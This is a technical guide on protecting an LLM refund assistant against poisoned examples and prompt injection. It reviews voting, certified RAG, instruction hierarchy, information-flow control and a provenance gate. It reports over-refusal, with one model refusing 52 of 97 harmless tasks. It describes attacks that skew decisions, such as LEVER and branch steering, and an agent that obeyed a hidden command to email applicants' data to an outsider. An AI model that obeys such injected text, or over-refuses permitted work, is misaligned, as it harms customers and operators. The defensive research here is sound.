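Even one malicious item can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) put a prompt injection in one of ten retrieved documents. On a set of general questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when the bad document came first and to 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 77% to 49% when it came first and to 64% when it came last. Capping the number of untrusted examples therefore offers little protection against prompt injection. The worst position also differed between the models, so the desk can't rely on a fixed safe position for the partner example.

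A wrong refund decision contains no command, and it would appear alongside three correct staff examples, so it might do less harm. The desk can measure this by inserting refund examples with decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many answers change. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a suitable design, which corrupts one of four examples, tries each of the four positions and repeats every trial three times. With 60 requests, that gives 720 comparisons.

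A cap adds almost no computation. It reduces relevance only when two or more legitimate partner examples are among the best matches, because the software then replaces all but one with less similar staff examples.

### Voting over isolated groups

Voting limits the influence of a bad example that has already been retrieved. The application splits the retrieved examples into non-overlapping groups, runs the model on the same request once with each group, and takes the decision with the most votes. Each example can therefore affect only one vote.

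Suppose five groups all vote "approve". If an attacker corrupts two of them and turns both to "refuse", the vote becomes 3 to 2 and the decision stays the same. Each corrupted group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If V<sub>1</sub> is the winner's vote count and V<sub>2</sub> the runner-up's, the decision survives any k corrupted groups when

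V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub> ≥ 2k + 1.

A 5 to 0 vote therefore survives two corrupted groups, a 4 to 1 vote survives one, and a 3 to 2 vote survives none. Within those limits, bad examples can't change the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. For example, all five groups may agree on the wrong answer if they contain cases decided under last year's policy. The guarantee also requires the model to always give the same output for the same prompt, because random variation could change a vote without any attack.

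In the cracked-lid case, voting alone fails because the partner's examples decide the vote in three of the five groups. The desk can prevent this by putting all partner examples in one group, where they share a single vote however many there are. Group size also matters, because larger groups give the model more examples to work from but produce fewer votes, so an attacker needs to corrupt fewer groups. Ten examples, for instance, could form ten groups of one or five groups of two.

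Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared a single trained model with a set of 20 that voted on each token. An attacker altered 10% of the training data to influence what a small model, OLMo-1B, wrote about three subjects. At a low temperature, attack success ranged from 9% to 36% with the single model and stayed below 2% with the vote. According to the paper, its formal guarantees are conservative, so voting may do better against real attacks than they suggest.

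### Certified results for retrieved documents

Researchers call a result certified when they can prove that no attack within a stated limit would change it. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly and can certify. The proof covers every attack within the limit, so a cleverer attack within that limit can't lower the figure.

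In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG, which uses voting to answer questions from retrieved documents. They gave it ten passages per question, each in its own group, and let the attacker insert one passage with any content. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply counts votes.

Written answers are harder to count because two correct ones can use different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore collects the keywords that appear in several answers and has the model write a final answer from them. Another adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token across the groups.

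| Task and model | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified against one bad passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama-2-7B | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, Mistral-7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Short answers, Llama-2-7B, next-token probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The two short-answer rows use different question sets, so they don't show which version is better. Multiple choice is the closest match to the desk's choice between "approve", "refuse" and "escalate", and there voting lowered ordinary accuracy by only one point. Certified accuracy was much lower for written answers, and it fell to zero when half of the passages were bad. RobustRAG did better than its certificates guaranteed against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tested. Some of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against undefended models, but none succeeded more than 15%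 of the time against RobustRAG. The tests used models that are now old and at most 100 questions per dataset.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a single call with all ten passages. The increase was well below tenfold because each call contained only one passage. Splitting the examples across calls would help the refund desk less, because every call has to repeat the template, the policy and the customer's request. If these take up 1,000 tokens and each example takes up 150, an ordinary prompt with four examples has 1,600 tokens. Five groups of two examples need 6,500 tokens, about four times as many. The desk could reduce the extra processing by reusing the model's processing of the repeated text, or by voting only on expensive claims.

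Shen and colleagues tried to keep more of the documents' detail. Their system gets a separate answer from each document, marks which answers contradict each other, and finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions. The model then answers again with that whole set in its prompt. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. Because rank only breaks ties, it can't push out useful evidence as Aegis's higher trust weight did.

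In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, a prompt injection in the top document reduced accuracy on one question set from 66.0% to 59.6% with this defense, from 66.6% to 31.2% with no defense, and from 60.4% to 57.6% with RobustRAG.

This method's guarantee is weaker than that of a vote count. It depends on at most a fifth of the documents being bad and on the program that checks for contradictions rarely making mistakes. Even then, the guarantee is strong only with many documents. The method also needs ten separate answers, up to 45 comparisons and a final answer.

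The refund desk could use a simpler version. Because there are three possible decisions, its software can compare the answers directly, and the largest consistent set is the examples that led to the most common decision. If the desk ranks staff examples above partner examples, staff examples settle any tie.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated model calls by working with embeddings. It forms small subsets of the retrieved texts, finds a subset close to most of the others and averages its vectors. When a fifth of the texts were poisoned, it reached 71% accuracy on one dataset, and the attack success rate was 1%.

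The method needs more than half of the subsets to be free of poisoned text. If two of ten texts are poisoned, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 groups of three are. The guarantee only limits how far an attack can move the final vector, so the answer could still be wrong. This makes the method a poor fit for refund examples, because two cases about a cracked lid may have almost the same vector even if one is labelled "approve" and the other "refuse".

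### Certified results for worked examples

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG protect documents that supply facts, rather than worked examples. The closest certified result for examples is *FCert* (2024), a method that classifies an input by its distance from labelled examples. For each possible label, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, so a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result. FCert's proof doesn't extend to in-context learning, because a language model processes the examples together and one example can affect how the model uses the others.

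In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model learns both the real task and the attacker's hidden rule from poisoned examples in a prompt. Their defence uses confidence and similarity scores to favour clean examples, and they report an average improvement of 26.02% over earlier defences. The defence has no formal guarantee, however, so a new attack could be more effective against it than those tested.

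Researchers have already run language models on isolated groups of worked examples, but their aim was to protect private data. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a method by Wu and colleagues that splits private examples into separate subsets, calls the model for each and combines the answers. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests how much information such methods still reveal. Privacy methods also add random noise when they combine the answers, which the refund desk would leave out because it could change a close vote.

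The vote-counting argument doesn't depend on what the groups contain, so it applies to worked examples without a new proof. The results for documents don't show how often the desk's groups would agree, but the desk can measure this by running past requests through five groups of carefully checked staff examples. The share of requests in which at least four groups reach the correct decision is the desk's certified accuracy against one corrupted group. This share will probably be lowest for borderline claims, where a single bad example is most likely to change the decision.

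The certificate covers the decision but not the two-sentence reason that goes with it. The desk should take the reason from a group that voted for the winning decision and contained only staff examples. Otherwise, a correct approval could still go out with a partner's wording about why cracked lids don't normally qualify.

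## Limiting what an admitted example or template can cause

If a partner's wrong example gets past review and the retrieval rules and into the prompt, the refund desk can still limit the damage. It can control where the example appears in the prompt, what form the model's answer takes, which actions can follow from that answer, and which cases need a person's approval.

### Position in the prompt

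Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for instructions that conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks system text first, then the user's message, then earlier conversation turns, and finally tool results (text that other software returns to the model). *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several ways to teach a model this order: training it to ignore instructions embedded in data, using reinforcement learning on examples of conflicts, and adding a signal to the input that marks which part of the prompt each piece of text came from.

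The developer's software decides which rank a piece of text gets. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares four programming interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds that a structured tool result keeps the lowest rank even when Anthropic's interface carries it inside a user message. Ordinary text pasted into the same message gets the user's rank.

| Place for a partner's example | Rank | Consequence for the refund desk |
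|---|---|---|
| System or developer text | Highest | A command hidden in the example competes with the desk's own rules |
| Simulated earlier exchange | The user's rank or just below | The partner's decision looks like the model's own earlier answer |
| Tool result | Lowest | The model should distrust any command in the example |

Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, so it tells developers to put third-party content only there, never in system prompts or plain user text. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* presents measures like this as additions to the model's own resistance. OpenAI also trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. It advises developers to put worked examples in the developer message. This suits the refund desk's staff examples but gives a partner's text too much authority, so the desk could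 supply partner examples as search tool results instead.

A borrowed template can't go in the lowest-priority position, because the model has to follow it. The desk can put the template in the user message and keep its own rules, such as when to escalate, in the system text. If the two conflict, the model should then follow the desk's rules.

How well this training works depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 949 prompt injection attempts on each of five models with no other defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of attempts on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, which probably lowered its attack success rate.

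Extra training can help small models too. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep to its system prompt, and the attack success rate on the easiest AgentDojo tasks fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. The share of user tasks the model completed during attacks rose from 24.9% to 31.8%.

Developers who can't retrain a model can mark untrusted text or repeat the task after it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no defence, 66.2% with marked text and 69.9% with the task repeated. With a program that detects injections, it completed only 32.0%, so a defence can prevent more useful work than the attack does.

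*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows finer distinctions by putting a numbered privilege tag around each instruction, so one message can contain instructions of several ranks. Only the order of the numbers should matter, but current models behaved differently when the numbers changed and the order stayed the same.

These methods settle conflicts between instructions, so they may do little to reduce the influence of a wrong refund decision, which contains none.

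### Telling the model how credible a source is

The software can also attach a note on each source's credibility. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tested this against an attack on systems that turn documents into a graph of facts and answer questions from it. Each entry ended with a sentence rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for entries from questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The attack's success rate on one set of questions fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

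The other defences in that study were much less effective. Rewording the question lowered attack success by at most 2.9 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Comparing the reasoning behind three answers to the same question stopped about 10% of attacks on two datasets and was ineffective on a third.

Nearly half of the attacks still worked, even though the notes were always right about which sources were questionable. An attacker could also write "the trustworthiness of this paragraph is 5/5" into the poisoned text. The refund desk's software should therefore add its notes outside the partner's text and escape any imitation notes inside that text.

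A general warning is less useful than a note on each item, and it can backfire. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) studied models that recommend products from web pages, some of which an attacker had planted. A prompt to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources made almost no difference to open-weight models, and it made the closed models 2 to 44 percentage points more vulnerable. The desk should test any such warning on its own model before relying on it.

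### Restricting the form of the answer

An application can limit a model's answer to fixed fields and permitted values. With constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, so a field with the options "approve", "refuse" and "escalate" can't contain anything else.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks answer types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice among n options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits, and free text has no such limit. The desk's choice among three decisions carries at most about 1.6 bits, too few for a hidden command to leak a customer's address through the decision field. But a bad example can still cause the desk to deny a refund, because "refuse" is a valid value.

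The desk can narrow this gap by asking the model what the customer's message says, and leaving the decision to ordinary code. The model would fill in three fields:

```
opened:  yes | no | unclear
fault:   cracked | chipped | not_working | none | unclear
quote:   the customer's words that support these answers
```

The code takes everything else from the retailer's records. With an invented one-year limit for faults, it might read:

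```
days = today - order.delivery_date
if opened or fault is "unclear", or quote is not in message: escalate
eligible = (opened is "no" and days <= 30)
           or (fault is not "none" and days <= 365)
amount = order.price_paid - order.already_refunded
```

The partner's kettle example no longer affects the return period, because the code compares its 20 days with the retailer's 30. No example can raise the amount either, because the model never supplies it. Microsoft similarly advises developers to treat the values a model chooses for tool calls as untrusted input and check them against a list of allowed values. If the desk's model supplied an order number, for instance, the code would have to confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

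Code can check only what the retailer has on record. If a partner's examples lead the model to treat a cracked lid as normal wear, the model may enter "none" under fault, and the code will then apply the policy correctly to a false description.

### Withholding tools

An agent that can make payments or send messages needs limits on its actions as well as its answers. The simplest rule is to withhold the tools for these actions as soon as untrusted text enters the conversation. Information-flow control is a more general version. As Microsoft describes it, the system labels all data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent acts. Louck's rule for serious actions works on the same principle.

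*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced a design of this kind called FIDES. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Without reading the email, the planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model with no tools summarise the email. If the next step depends on the contents, the planner can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question.

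The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | No control | Tools withheld after untrusted text | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful injections with no control and none with either form of protection. However, the agent completed far fewer tasks with protection, especially in banking, where many tasks require it to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES did worse than the simpler rule on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Microsoft now offers FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework.

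A related design called CaMeL makes the planner write a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, partly because the planner has to know the exact layout of each tool's reply in advance.

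CaMeL also failed when agents passed text to one another. In one test, a database contained a hidden command to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents kept the text away from their planners, but the coordinating agent then pasted a summary of the text into the instructions for a third agent, which obeyed the command. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in the study but lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

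Both designs need correct labels at the start. FIDES normally trusts the system and user messages, so a partner example pasted into either would count as trusted unless the desk labelled it separately. The same is true of a public template, which is trusted because it directs the planner. Information-flow control can't protect the desk from a bad template that the desk has chosen to trust.

### Why a skewed decision gets through

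A refund agent built on CaMeL might follow this program:

```
d = isolated_model(request, policy, examples)
if d is "approve":  pay(order)
if d is "refuse":   send_refusal(order)
if d is "escalate": pass_to_staff(order)
```

A partner's example can't add a line that sends the customer list to an outsider, but it can change d from "approve" to "refuse", and the program will then send a refusal as its developers intended. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because both branches were already in the program. FIDES has the same limit. Its developers note that an email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send as usual.

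A stricter policy could require every value in a payment or refusal to come from trusted data, but the desk would then have to decide without partner examples.

### Persuading a model that can only choose

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, November 2026) tested how far an attacker can use outside text to skew the decisions of typed decision models. These models return only a probability, one of several options or a score. The attacks focused on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Earlier researchers had found that explicit prompt injection steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target.

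The attack, called LEVER, attaches up to ten short comments to a case, each labelled as external. The comments may contain arguments but may not add facts, contradict the record, claim authority or tell the model what to answer. New facts can justify a different decision, so excluding them ensures that any change from a correct decision is an error. In the strongest earlier attack, 99 of 125 successes had added facts.

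One model writes the comments, which can reinterpret a fact, add a step of reasoning, propose another reading of the question's test, or make a wrong option look better supported. A second model, which isn't given the right answer, rejects comments that break the rules. The attack then builds on the comments that change the target's probabilities most.

Wang and colleagues used 300 questions from three public benchmarks and attacked the 216 that Jev answered correctly. LEVER changed 75 of those answers (34.7%), and an independent model confirmed that 65 of the 75 successes had followed the rules. The success rate was 65.7% on questions about long stories, which call for an overall judgement, compared with 22.0% on yes-or-no questions and 19.0% on ratings of film reviews. Success rates were higher, from 47% to 67%, on five small models (at most about 9 billion parameters) that the researchers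 ran on their own computers.

The researchers then replayed the 75 successful attacks against several defences. They also reran LEVER on a smaller set of questions so it could adapt to each defence.

| Defence on Jev | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in attack success after LEVER adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore outside opinions | 55% | 30% |
| Markers around each comment | 57% | 30% |
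| Markers between all the words | 49% | 24% |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Uncertain answers sent to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Provenance gate | 100% | Not tested |

The first four defences are prompt-based, and none blocked more than 52% of attacks on the local models. The written instruction blocked only 2 of 57 on one model. The best choice varied between models. Sending uncertain answers to a person blocked more attacks on Jev, but it would have escalated 26% of Jev's correct decisions when there was no attack.

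The provenance gate doesn't try to judge the comments. It asks the model to decide without them:

1. The software removes all text from sources that have no authority over the facts.
2. The model decides from the case record and any updates from authorised sources.
3. The gate returns that decision. If the outside comments had led to a different one, it holds the change and reports it.

The attacker's text can't affect the result if the labels are right and the model gives the same answer to the same input. The gate blocked every replayed attack on all six models and needed at most one extra query per case. This follows from the design, because a comment can't change a decision that the model made without seeing it. Deleting the comments would have worked just as well in these tests, but unlike deleting all added text, the gate still accepts updates from authorised sources.

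### When the gate holds back a legitimate change

If a customer or partner points out a mistake in the record, the gate by design keeps the correction from taking effect until an authorised person confirms it and enters it as an update. This delays valid corrections, and the harm depends on how often outsiders are right.

The gate can also hold changes from authorised sources. These sources should update facts without quietly changing the rule, so the gate uses the model to check whether an update changes the facts or the rule. Wang and colleagues tested this with one legitimate update to each of 18 records. The gate held none of the updates with Jev and three of the local models, but it held 6.2% with another local model and 45.5% with the smallest. With so few updates, the true rate for Jev could be above 10%. The gate also sends a case to a person when the decision made without outside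 text falls exactly between two possible answers.

The refund desk can use the same method by running a request with staff examples alone, then again with the partner examples included. Wang and colleagues tested comments on a case, not worked examples, but their argument still applies because the first run contains nothing from a partner. If the desk always keeps the first decision, it loses any useful knowledge from the partner examples. It could instead send the request to staff whenever the two runs produce different decisions.

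### Human approval

Human approval can let an agent complete some tasks that strict permissions would block. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparisons overstate the drawbacks of information-flow control. Those comparisons are between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one that never asks for approval, although real agents often have to ask before they do something serious. On AgentDojo, simple information-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion, because the agent had to ask only when the labels didn't show that an action was safe.

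Kolluri and colleagues also let their agent ask a person to endorse a piece of data once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Vetting a partner example works much the same way and has the same weakness, since one mistaken endorsement affects every later use. The study counted approvals and assumed a person would grant them, so it doesn't show how often people notice a bad action.

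A reviewer can't rely on the model's tone to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The refund desk should therefore show its reviewer the order, the policy and the customer's message before showing the model's draft.

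### The refund desk with these limits

The desk can split its work between two model calls. In the first, the model uses staff examples to fill in the fields about the customer's message. Code then works out whether the customer is eligible and how much to pay, and staff approve any refund above £100. In the second call, the model receives the final decision and writes the reply, using partner examples to guide the wording. Code rejects a reply that contains a link or the wrong amount. A partner can still make the reply cold or confusing, but can't change who gets a refund.

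The desk can also keep some of the benefit of partner examples by including them in the first call and sending any disagreement to staff.

Suppose the desk handles 2,000 requests a month and one in ten retrieves a partner example. If, as in the earlier vetting example, 9% of those 200 decisions change when the partner examples are present, staff have 18 disagreements to settle. The table is based on six minutes per case.

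| Check | Cases per month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements over partner examples | 18 | 1.8 hours |
| Refunds above £100, if 8% of requests qualify | 160 | 16 hours |
| Random sample of 30 refusals | 30 | 3 hours |
| Every request, for comparison | 2,000 | 200 hours |

The sample of refusals matters because an approval rule for large payments does not catch wrongful refusals. It also misses small payments. If a bad staff example led the desk to approve 50 false claims of £90 each, the desk would lose £4,500 without any single refund reaching the limit. A daily cap on the total that the software can pay without approval would bound that loss.

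These checks make customers wait. If staff work from nine to six on weekdays, someone who asks for a £150 refund as the desk closes on Friday will wait at least 63 hours. Raising the limit would shorten the queue but allow larger mistakes.

The fixed fields also make the desk somewhat less flexible. Staff might sensibly offer a replacement lid or a partial refund, but the code above can only pay the full amount, refuse or escalate. Each new option requires changing the code and testing it again. A mistake in the code could also do more damage than a bad example. Typing 14 instead of 30 for the return period would affect every unopened return, not just those that retrieve a particular kettle case.
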